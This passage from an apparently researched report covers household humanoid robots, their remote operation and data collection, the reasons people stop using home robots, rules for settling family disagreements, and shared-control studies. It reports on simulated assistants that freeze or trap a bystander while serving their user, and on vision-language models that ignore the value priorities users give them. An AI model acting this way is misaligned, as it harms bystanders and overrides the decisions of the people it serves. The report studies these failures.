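The best-known model is NEO, from the American company 1X. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X designed NEO to fold laundry, put things on shelves and tidy up on a schedule that the owner sets by voice or in an app. But the robots that the first owners receive will do only basic tasks by themselves, and 1X has blocked cooking for now. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to Market Business News. 1X plans to start deliveries in the United States in 2026 and in other countries from 2027.

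Figure, a Californian company, has a broader aim: a single humanoid system for everyday work in both homes and workplaces, which it says it is working towards in *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*. A family that wants help with towels doesn't need a robot that can also work in a factory, so this breadth matters more to Figure than to the family. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure's latest system is still a research milestone and not a consumer product.

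In Tau Robotics' invitation-only pilot, up to 1,000 San Francisco households can pay $30 an hour for a humanoid robot that vacuums, wipes kitchen counters and takes out the trash, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco* reports that Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, wants to reach people who have seldom or never hired cleaners. Customers who dislike the result can stop booking, and they have no expensive purchase to justify, so repeat bookings would be a fairly clear sign that they want the service.

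Other makers have different goals. Maule reports in *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* that UniX AI has announced deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that makes beds, cleans toilets and fries eggs. Realbotix (2026) designed its Echo robots for companionship, education and wellness, and plans to deliver the first 250 in the second half of 2027. Tesla aims to deliver Optimus to its first customers by the end of 2027, according to Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*.

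### Figure's trials in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure published the results of trials in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robot had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure first trained the robot's control model, Helix 2.5, on Index, its collection of data on human behaviour. It then trained a separate version for each chore on data from other places. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure collected no data in the 30 homes beforehand and did not adjust the model for any of them. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot.

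For comparison, Figure trained a second set of models on the same chores but without Index. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, reproduces the results:

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
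| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure rounds the last number up to 9% in its text. The two sets of models had the same design and chore training, and Figure ran the evaluations blind, so the difference is good evidence that the behaviour data helped.

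It is harder to tell how useful a 56% success rate would be at home. Figure gave no partial credit, so a run that left one toy under the sofa counted as a failure, just like a run in which the robot did nothing. A robot with an independent chance of about 94% of putting away each of 14 toys would put away all of them in only about 40% of runs. Many parents would still be glad of a run that left one toy on the floor.

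But at these rates, someone who wanted all three chores done every day would get them all done on only about one day in six. They would also have to check each room for what the robot had missed. The time limit for folding four towels was 12 minutes. The research group Epoch AI assesses autonomous robots on reliability, how well their skills transfer to new places, speed relative to people, and cost. Figure's success rates mainly measure the first two.

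Figure also defined success. A robot following Figure's rule for toys would put a child's block castle in the basket. A towel counted as folded only if its four corners were within about an inch of each other, which some households would not care about. The scores show how often the robot reached its designed goal. To measure the preference gap, Figure would have to ask residents whether they liked the result.

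The three chores only partly match what people say they want. Tidying was popular in the German survey, but Figure did not test floor cleaning, the most consistent favourite across the surveys. Tau's robots do vacuum, but Koch told CBS News that people mostly direct where the robots vacuum.

A robot can also complete a chore without achieving what the parent wanted. The parents who gave toy tidying a high score in the survey by Xu and colleagues were picturing a robot that could hardly hold anything, so they probably wanted help getting their children to tidy. A humanoid that picks up every toy also leaves the floor clear, but a parent who wants a child to learn to tidy may prefer a robot that only gives reminders.

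### Remote workers and training data

When NEO can't do a task, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who controls the robot from the United States with a virtual-reality headset. The employee sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in an early test by a Wall Street Journal reporter. SMARTmania reports that in an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to fetch water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, even under human control. These reports are from a year ago or describe early trials, so they are a poor guide to what NEO can do now.

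1X gives owners some control over remote sessions. The employee can connect only at a time the owner has scheduled and after the owner lets them in. Lights on the robot's head change colour while somebody is steering it. 1X also promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. But blurring people doesn't hide the letters on a table, and NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter. Owners can also steer the robot with a headset, which keeps strangers out, but they then have to do the chore themselves through the robot.

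For some buyers, remote help may defeat the purpose of having a robot. Some of the people with physical disabilities in the interview study wanted time alone without human helpers. A buyer who wants the same would not be alone while a person helped remotely, even if the chore got done just as well.

Buyers can take remote human control into account only if they know about it. Maule notes that people quietly steer some robots that are marketed as autonomous. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote operators partly controlled the Optimus robots as they served drinks, and Tesla did not explain this during the presentation, according to Dir.bg. 1X, by contrast, advertises its remote help as a feature.

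The remote sessions also give 1X data for training its AI model. Data from homes is especially valuable because each home has different objects in different places and keeps changing. 1X's founder and chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes, which the company needs to improve the robot. Sharing data is optional, and 1X promises that NEO will work without it.

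Tau uses video from its robots' cameras in a similar way. Technicians supervise the robots through headsets and step in when one gets stuck. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could record private items such as receipts and bills. When asked about security, Koch said that Tau has "full control" over the data because it owns the cameras, networking and computers. This might reassure customers who worry about hackers, but not those who don't want Tau itself to have the video.

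Tau's prices suggest it may care about the data as much as the cleaning fees. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so at $30 an hour it would have to clean for nearly 1,700 hours to cover that cost, not counting technicians' pay. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029. Until then, customers may be getting cheap cleaning partly because they are helping Tau develop a product.

A robot's maker and its buyer can both want a better robot but disagree about what it should do on a given day. The owner wants clean dishes, while the maker also benefits from recordings of unfamiliar kitchens and may learn more from a difficult task than from another easy one. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, which serves only its user, a robot that also collects data serves its maker too. 1X and Tau may never let their own interests affect which chores their robots do, but a customer would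 find this hard to check.

Whether it is fair to exchange privacy for a robot that improves over time depends partly on how long someone plans to use it. A buyer who keeps NEO for years should benefit from those improvements, but someone who needs help for a few months after an operation would give up the same privacy and benefit much less. The robot may also record visitors and children who haven't agreed to it.

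Makers can collect training data without putting robots in customers' homes. Figure has people film their daily activities with a phone app and wearable cameras. Levi reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that more than 86,000 people take part each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. People who sign up to film themselves at least know they are providing data, though their cameras may also record others in the household.

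Physical safety also limits who can use these robots. Goldberg warned that humanoids are heavy, can fall over, and may hit someone while thrashing around to get up. He said nobody would want one near a child or a baby. Tau's technicians watch for people getting too close and can make a robot lie down. But if Goldberg is right, these robots are least suitable for families with young children, even though those families have the most toys to pick up.

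### How long people keep using home robots

Most research on long-term use concerns robots that talk, give reminders or keep people company. Xu and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people generally used their robots less after a few weeks and often stopped completely before six months. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk describe an older study that placed 70 robots in homes for six months. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use at first, and must have a practical use for people to keep it.

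*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of care robots that people used at home. The studies lasted from two days to four years, and all but two focused on people aged 50 or over. The table lists some barriers to use that the studies reported.

| Barrier | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Poor performance | 23 |
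| Robot did not match expectations | 20 |
| Hard to use | 16 |
| Not useful enough | 9 |
| Privacy concerns | 7 |
| Too little novelty | 5 |
| Cost | 4 |

These are counts of studies that mentioned a barrier, so they don't show how many people stopped because of it. Cost may rank low because participants don't usually have to buy the robot. In five of the studies, taking part in research was a reason to use the robot. Ordinary buyers don't have that reason and might give up sooner, though having spent $20,000 might make them more patient.

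### Why people stop

The most common barrier was poor performance, including breakdowns, speech recognition errors, lost connections and trouble getting around the home. Someone who gives up on a robot for this reason may still want what it was built to do, so better engineering could lead them to use it again. Figure's results suggest that the engineering is improving quickly, but humanoids attempt harder tasks than the care robots did.

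A robot can also work properly and still be of little use. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that people often lost interest once they were familiar with what a robot could do. This may matter less for chore robots, because a robot that folds towels doesn't have to stay entertaining. The low numbers for long-term use may therefore underestimate how much people will keep using humanoids like NEO. But owners could still give up on a chore robot if preparing the room, watching the robot and correcting its mistakes took longer than doing the chore themselves.

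People may stop using even a helpful robot because of its cost. In the review, people worried about the cost of electricity as well as the purchase price. Someone who lost interest in NEO after six months would have spent $2,994 on a subscription or $20,000 on buying it outright, so a subscription limits the loss for people who are unsure what they want. Subscribers may also cancel only because they found a cheaper way to get the same help.

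Owners sometimes stop using a robot because they have no choice. When the American company Embodied ran out of money in December 2024, it told owners of Moxie, its companion robot for children, that the robots would stop working because they depended on its online service. In usage records, these children would all appear to abandon Moxie at the same time, whether or not they still liked it. NEO's owners will also depend on 1X for remote help and for the training that is supposed to give the robot new skills.

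Finally, people may stop using a robot because they never shared the goal it was designed for. In 27 of the 39 studies, developers designed the robots without the intended users, and only one study involved users fully in the design. Some of the robots came from companies that started with a technology and then looked for a use for it.

A robot designed without its users can still succeed. In the longest study in the review, older people used a talking doll called Hyodol for up to four years. Eight of them seemed to be completely cut off from their families, and all the participants said they felt less lonely or bored. The doll gave them company they wanted and did not have. In another study, relatives of two participants were less interested in Paro, a robotic animal that costs about $6,000, because they preferred to play with their dogs at home.

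## Whose goal should a household robot follow when people disagree?

A robot that suits the person who bought it can still bother everybody else at home. The buyer usually sets it up, but their partner may not have chosen it, and a child may have to do what it says. The buyer may have bought it because of an older relative. A carer may have to work beside it, and a guest may not know that it has a camera.

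### How wishes differ within a home

For *Robots for Joy, Robots for Sorrow*, Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019) spent six months working with people who look after a relative with dementia. Thirteen family carers (average age 70) and three nursing students designed ten robots using foam shapes and cards showing possible functions. One robot, meant for both people in a couple, would play jukebox songs and get them to dance.

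Other designs followed the carer's goal. Kenneth's wife had dementia, cancer and diabetes. For a while popsicles were the only food she enjoyed, and she wanted more than ten a day. He imagined a robot that would bring her a few, then firmly tell her to wait until tomorrow. The robot would be the "bad guy" so that he would not have to argue with her. Another carer, whose relative disliked taking his medicine, wanted a pill robot to speak in the voice of the relative's doctor. Moharana and colleagues warn that such imitation could deceive people with dementia.

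The people with dementia did not design any of the robots. Kenneth's wife might well have asked for one that kept bringing popsicles.

Parents and children disagree too. In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) asked them separately what a small talking robot should be allowed to know and pass on, then had each family settle on joint answers. In the six families they analysed, parents and children agreed on only about half the questions before conferring. Surprisingly, the children said yes more often. One girl thought the robot could tell parents that a child had eaten an extra cookie, but her mother objected that "a robot doesn't need to tattle on you".

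The joint answers differed significantly from the children's original answers but not from the parents'. With so few families, this is only weak evidence that parents usually prevail.

People's expectations also vary between countries. In *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, Li, Milani and colleagues (2019) listed ten norms for household robots: safety, consideration for feelings, privacy, security of information, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation of people's behaviour, honesty, and loyalty to the owner. They wrote 15 scenarios in which these norms conflict, and 301 Americans and 435 Chinese people rated each possible action online from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

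| Situation | Action | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| There is an emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| The robot lacks payment details for groceries | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look in the purchase history | 3.72 | 4.47 |

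In the allergy case, both groups rated telling only the owner highest. But the survey put respondents in the position of the host, and a guest with a severe allergy might prefer to be told directly. The Chinese respondents were about ten years younger on average, so culture may not explain all of the difference between the countries.

### One night, four rules

Suppose a woman buys a robot after her father, who lives with her, has a fall. She wants it to check on him at night. She, her partner, her son and her father score each option from −10 to 10, where 0 means as good as leaving the robot on its charger. The numbers are invented.

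| Option | Owner | Partner | Son | Father | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter his bedroom every hour and take a picture | 9 | 3 | −2 | −8 | 2 |
| Listen from the hall and enter if it hears a fall | 6 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| Come only when he calls | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The son dislikes having a microphone outside his room, and the partner expects the robot to wake her when the father calls. The robot would choose a different option under each of the four rules below.

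### Obey the owner

Under this rule, the robot considers only the owner's scores and chooses the option with the highest one. So it enters the father's bedroom every hour, although he rates this at −8.

The rule is easy to build and predict, and it makes clear who is responsible. *COMMET* (2025), a system for handling interruptions to a home robot's work, comes close to this rule. If another person tries to give the robot a command, the system treats this as a conflict, and a language model resolves it using five earlier examples of the user's preferences.

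Owners seem to want their robots to obey them. Li, Milani and colleagues asked whether a robot that had seen an accident should give evidence to an investigator. Respondents preferred that it do so only if its owner told it to (5.40), rather than always tell the truth (4.71). But they were imagining their own robot, and Americans rated truthfulness lower when the owner was responsible for the accident (3.99) than when the owner was not (4.70).

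The main objection is that paying for a robot gives nobody a right to decide what happens in another adult's bedroom. A robot that serves one person can also take options away from others without anyone asking it to. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user while a bystander moves around the same five-by-five grid. They measured each person's "empowerment", meaning how much that person's own moves over the next three steps affect what happens. Of two people locked in separate rooms, the one with a key has more of it. The assistant disempowers the bystander if this difference is above zero:

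```
bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random
  − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant
```

Boxes in the grid could block either person's way. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. This table shows how often they disempowered the bystander, with 100 random layouts for each row:

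| What the assistant could do | Increase user's empowerment | Infer user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any loss counts under this definition, however small, so rates near 50% do not show that bystanders fared badly. The 96% rate is stronger evidence that they did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. In another layout, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

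The simulated bystanders could not complain or push back, as real ones would. But a robot that waits in a narrow hallway to be near its owner could still block someone with a walking frame in much the same way.

### Add up weighted preferences

The robot could instead multiply each person's score for an option by a weight, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. With equal weights, listening from the hall has the highest total, 6, so the robot does that. The father would prefer to call the robot himself, but he finds this acceptable.

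The result depends on the weights. If the father's scores count double, because it is his bedroom, coming when he calls wins by 9 to 7. If the owner's scores count triple, the hourly pictures win with 20 points, ahead of 18 for listening. The main objection to this rule is that there is no neutral way to choose between these weights. Yang and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment, weighted equally. In 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and the researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

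People can also exaggerate their scores. If the owner gave the hourly pictures a 10 and the other two night-time options −10 each, the pictures would win with a total of 3. Even honest scores may not be comparable, since two people who like an option equally may give it different scores, such as 9 and 5.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that robots weigh reasons instead. Each option and each reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1. Reasons then support or oppose the options:

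```
E = total strength of supporting reasons − total strength of opposing reasons
pull = E² / (1 + E²)
strength = base + (1 − base) × pull     if E is above 0
strength = base − base × pull           otherwise
```

In the paper's example, a robot tests how frail an older person is, and the person and their carer disagree about repeating a test. Suppose the option "repeat" has a base score of 0.5. The carer's reason for repeating the test has a strength of 0.6, and the older person's reason against, that it feels unsafe, has a strength of 0.7. E is then 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which lowers the option's strength to about 0.495. If "do not repeat" has the same base score and the reasons count the other way, its strength is about 0.505, so the two options are nearly tied. If the robot then detects a risk of falling and adds it as a reason against repeating, with a strength of 0.8, "repeat" drops to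 0.28 and "do not repeat" rises to 0.72.

Both people can see and dispute the reason that changed the decision, which they can't easily do when they see only totals of 6 and 5. But someone still has to set the base scores. Adding another reason always strengthens a person's side unless the scores are already at their limits, so this method may favour whoever argues most. Civit and colleagues illustrated the method with a case study but did not test whether families or patients find the outcomes fair.

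### Give each person a veto

If each person has a veto, the robot rules out every option that someone rates below zero, then chooses from what is left. The father vetoes the pictures, the son vetoes listening, and the partner vetoes coming when called, so the robot stays on its charger.

A veto protects people who could be outvoted, and it works well for simple limits, such as keeping the robot out of one's own room. But it favours whoever wants things to stay as they are. If a grandson vetoes a microphone in the hall, for example, his grandfather could fall at night and lie there unheard until morning.

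The family could allow vetoes only for scores of −5 or lower, which would rule out only the pictures. But the robot would still need another rule to choose between the remaining options, and people might soon learn to score everything they disliked at −5.

A veto may be more useful as a reason to look for another option. Some of the families that Levinson and colleagues studied refused to choose yes or no and settled on "maybe" or an answer in between. The father might accept an option that the family had not thought of, and so had not scored, such as a sensor under his mattress that alerts the robot if he gets up and does not return.

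### Let authority depend on the matter

The robot could also work out what a decision is about, then follow the person with authority over that matter. If it is about the father's privacy in his own bedroom, he decides, and the robot comes only when he calls.

Families already do something like this. In the study by Levinson and colleagues, parents were more willing to adopt a child's answer about homework, especially when the child gave a reason. One boy let his father answer a question about showing advertisements to parents, since his father would be the one seeing them. The room alone didn't determine who had authority. For questions set in a child's bedroom, joint answers followed the parent's answer far more often than the child's (64% against 20%), perhaps because some of the questions concerned advertising and a brother's toy. For questions set in the kitchen, they followed the child's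 answer more often (60% against 30%).

The main objection is that people may disagree about what is at issue. The father thinks it is privacy, while his daughter thinks it is safety and might say that she or his doctor should decide. Her partner could add that a robot driving through the hall at night affects everyone who sleeps in the home. If the father had dementia, the family might also disagree about whether he could decide for himself.

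This still seems the best starting point for a home, because it limits the owner's power without letting anyone block everything. Families could add up their members' preferences on shared matters, such as when to vacuum the living room, and reserve vetoes for a few serious intrusions. They would still have to settle the difficult cases themselves.

### Can robots follow the rule they are given?

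A rule is useful only if the robot carries out the decision. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) is a benchmark that tests which human values robot software favours and whether users can change this. It contains 8,707 household scenarios, each with a picture, and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scenario. In one scenario, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor for safety or try to comfort her. Each action is labelled with the value it puts first, and the researchers also matched these values to the ten norms from the American and Chinese survey.

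They tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use. Each model chose the action it judged most appropriate, five times per scenario, with the actions in a different order each time. Every choice counted as a win for the value behind the chosen action over the values behind the others. A standard method called the Bradley-Terry model then converts these wins into a strength, s, for each value:

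```
P(A wins against B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))
```

For example, if safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, the model would choose safety over privacy 75% of the time. In the actual results, safety and accommodation consistently scored high, while privacy and security of information scored low across several models.

Han and colleagues then told the models which value to put first. When a model's default choice already served that value, it picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When the value conflicted with its default, it was correct only 13% to 25% of the time, averaging about 20%, which is about as good as choosing at random. Some models didn't recognise which action served which value, but even when they did, they were correct in only 16% to 29% of these conflicting cases.

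In the night-time example, the family might agree that the father decides and that his privacy comes first. A robot running one of these models could still go into his room, because it favours safety by default. However, the tests didn't involve moving robots, and most of the models were small (two to eight billion parameters), so larger ones may follow such instructions better. Extra training also raised one model's accuracy in the conflicting cases from 18% to 78%, although the test scenarios came from the same source as the training ones. Makers can probably fix much of this problem if they test for it.

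The benchmark provides much less evidence about people. Language models wrote the scenarios, the actions and the reactions of the people affected, and an image generator made the pictures. The researchers based the characters on details of real people from 64 countries, such as age, health and household size, but those people never saw the scenarios. The low rank of privacy therefore shows what the models choose, but can't by itself show that households would choose differently. In the survey by Li, Milani and colleagues, both groups preferred a robot that asked for payment details to one that looked them up, which suggests that households might. Researchers would have to give people the same scenarios as the models to measure the preference gap directly.

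### Why families may not see the problem coming

Families are unlikely to agree on a rule in advance if they don't expect to need one. In focus groups for *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots* (2023), Abbo and Belpaeme found that people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not fit their own values, and so were not worried about it. That is how Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*

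Robots may also influence people's judgement. Pusceddu and colleagues had 17 students and researchers choose which of two words better described a set of pictures, then hear the choices of two talking robots. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answers about a quarter of the time. The team had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well, so changing an answer mattered little, and people might be less willing to change their minds about their own bedroom. But a robot that said it thought hourly checks were sensible could still help the owner win a family argument, and the father might not suspect that the owner had chosen its settings.

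## Do people want the robot to take over?

People may want to do some of the work themselves even when a robot has the same goal. Someone steering a robot arm towards a glass of water would usually get it with less effort by letting the robot finish the job. In several experiments, people who got more help felt less in control or were no more satisfied, but in others they were glad of the help.

Most of these experiments used assistive arms, which stand on a table or wheelchair and are meant for people with limited use of their own arms. Placing the robot's hand takes six numbers, three for position and three for angle, but a joystick supplies only two or three at once, so the user has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the hand across the table to turning the wrist. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (2024) cites an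 expert user who could need up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to their mouth. Shared autonomy, which combines the person's commands with the robot's own actions, is meant to make this easier.

### Two ways to share control

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared two methods. The more common one, blending, predicts which single goal the person has and then mixes the two sets of commands:

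```
movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command
```

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the robot steers alone). Suppose the person pushes the hand left at 10 centimetres per second, the robot plans to move it forward at the same speed, and α is 0.3. The hand then moves left at 7 centimetres per second and forward at 3. Most systems raise α as they become more confident about the goal, and give no help below some threshold of confidence.

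Mixing the person's commands with the robot's can fail even when both plans are good. If the person steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, giving the two commands equal weight sends the hand straight into it.

Hindsight optimisation starts helping before the robot knows the goal. The robot gives each possible goal a probability, using the same kind of Bayesian inference as in the example with the two cups. It then looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

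```
expected cost(a) = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost(a, goal)
```

The cost of a movement *a* includes the lowest possible cost of finishing the task afterwards, as if the robot were about to learn the goal for certain. This assumption gives the method its name and makes it fast enough to update 50 times a second. It also means the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. The robot adds its chosen movement to the person's command.

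Suppose a robot is holding a fork, and there are two bites of food on a plate. Both are 30 centimetres ahead, one of them 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. To keep the sums simple, let the cost be the distance that remains after the next 10 centimetres of movement:

| Robot's movement | Distance to left bite | Distance to right bite | Expected, if each is 50% likely | Expected, if left is 90% likely |
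|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Straight ahead | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Towards left bite | 21.6 | 24.4 | 23.0 | 21.9 |
| Towards right bite | 24.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 24.1 |

When the bites are equally likely, a blending robot has no confidence in either and leaves all the steering to the person. A robot using hindsight optimisation moves straight ahead, because this brings the fork closer to both. Once the left bite is 90% likely, both robots help the person go left. Both robots also wait for the person when the hand is exactly halfway between two cups, because any movement towards one cup takes the hand away from the other.

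### Less effort without more satisfaction

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim, Knudsen and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. Some steered the hand themselves. The others clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it. By the end, both groups took about the same time, and the automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied.

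An earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), gives scores for the arm's effect on people's lives. On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00. This is weak evidence that people preferred manual control, because the difference is small compared with the spread within the automatic group (a standard deviation of 0.67) and the report gives no significance test for it. The automatic group also scored higher on self-esteem, one of the three parts of the scale. Each person used only one mode, so no one could compare the two.

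In the automatic group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the link was weak (−0.30). People seem to have forgiven their own clumsiness more readily than the robot's, although the groups were very small.

Javdani and colleagues had ten people, all with experience in robotics, try both of their methods, using joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Participants were faster with hindsight optimisation and moved the joysticks less, but felt significantly less in control. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though this lean towards blending was not statistically significant. One participant got faster with practice but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

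Some participants who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests it was taking a route they would not have chosen.

A harder task produced a different preference. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to line up a fork with one of three bites of food, and analysed the results of 22. Each person tried steering alone, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. People felt less in control the more the robot did, but they still ranked hindsight optimisation significantly above blending.

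The timing of the help probably explains much of this. People first had to turn the fork to point down, which meant switching modes repeatedly. The blending robot's confidence was too low for it to help until 29.4 seconds in, on average. With hindsight optimisation, people finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average. In the grasping task, by contrast, the blending robot turned the hand for them once they had steered it close to an object. People may have been willing to give up control of a tedious step but not of one they could do easily.

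Full autonomy was the fastest method and took the least effort. Participants still tended to prefer steering alone, but the difference was not significant. The autonomous robot chose the bite itself, and one person complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. The comparison therefore does not show whether people would have disliked a robot that took over completely but brought them the bite they wanted.

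### What people choose when they can set the level

Researchers can also let people set the robot's share themselves. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) did this with 24 people in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, using the blending formula. First, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. To measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions bring about what happens, they asked participants after a grasp whether the arm had obeyed their will and whether they had caused its movement. The sense of agency fell as α rose, and the arm tended to take a longer path when people felt more agency (a correlation of 0.52).

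Participants then got a dial for α and could turn it at any time during eight grasps, half of a water bottle and half of a golf ball on a tee. Over the 192 trials, the average setting was:

| Average setting of the dial | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| At or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Around 1 (robot chooses the direction) | 20.3% |
| 0 (person chooses the direction) | 4.7% |

The dial started at 0.5 every time, so the most common result could mean that people wanted an even split or that they left the dial alone. In two-thirds of the trials, they did not change it during the task. The extremes are more informative. People chose nearly full assistance about four times as often as none, although the researchers had told them that speed did not matter. But even at 1, the robot did not take over completely, because the person controlled the arm's speed with the joystick and could stop the arm by letting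 go.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people adjust a robot's help by asking for "more" or "less". In response, an operator changed how confident the robot had to be before it helped and how much control it could take. Participants had already tried steering alone and three preset levels of assistance, so they knew what the strongest level was like. Each person customised the help for two tasks, for 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, people chose a setting that was clearly slower than the strongest level, and in 14 their setting required more mode switches. Some people therefore gave up speed or ease for control, but in most rounds the setting they chose was not clearly slower.

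The four participants with spinal cord injuries asked for more help when they customised the second task. The 13 uninjured participants asked for less, even though this made their performance worse. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the many studies that test assistive arms on people who don't need one. An able-bodied student may enjoy the challenge of steering for an hour more than someone who depends on the arm for every meal would.

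Disabled users don't necessarily want full automation. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, asked 24 wheelchair users with limited use of their arms how much automation they would like, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a fully autonomous robot). The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. Participants wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential. They had just used a robot arm that suggested movements for them to accept, which may have led them to favor the middle of the scale.

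### When people accept the robot's lead

Javdani and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Gombolay and colleagues in which people and a robot assigned tasks to each other. People were willing to leave the decisions to the robot if the team worked together more smoothly. In a later study, Gombolay and colleagues found that people were less aware of what was going on when a robot assigned the tasks. People could therefore be content to let a robot decide and still be slower to notice a mistake.

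The result doesn't directly contradict the studies of robot arms. People still control their own hands when a robot decides who does which job, but someone who cannot use their hands may experience the arm as a replacement for those hands. Efficiency may also matter more to a team with a job to finish than to someone eating a snack at home.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report much stronger support for assistance. Their robot uses a language model to propose likely goals and keeps updating the list. After someone opens an oven, for example, it may add "put food in the oven". It compares the person's joystick movements with those each goal would require, and helps once it gives one goal a probability above 80%. Twelve people did tabletop chores with this system, with two other assistants, and by steering the robot without help. Eleven preferred the new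 system, and one preferred steering without help.

But they were not choosing to let the robot take over. When the system helped, α was only 0.1, so the person could always override it. The person also decided when to open and close the robot's hand, and the robot stopped helping if the joystick movements fitted none of the goals on the list. People finished about as quickly and as often as when they steered alone, but spent less time using the joystick.

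Participants also complained about the two rival assistants, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER carries out a whole task by itself once the user's intention has been confirmed, and participants said it kept interrupting them with wrong predictions. They said SAPS often resisted their commands, even though they had told it their goal aloud.

### Why people keep hold of the controls

Some people value control for its own sake. In the study of wheelchair users cited earlier, ten people at a sports event for veterans used a robot arm to make popcorn. They first used software that took over the fine movements when they touched a marked object on a screen. They then did everything by joystick. In a third session, they could ask for help at any point from a researcher acting as the software. The joystick was significantly more mentally demanding than the software, but seven people preferred it, and the other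 three preferred asking for help. One person said that using the joystick "makes me feel more independent".

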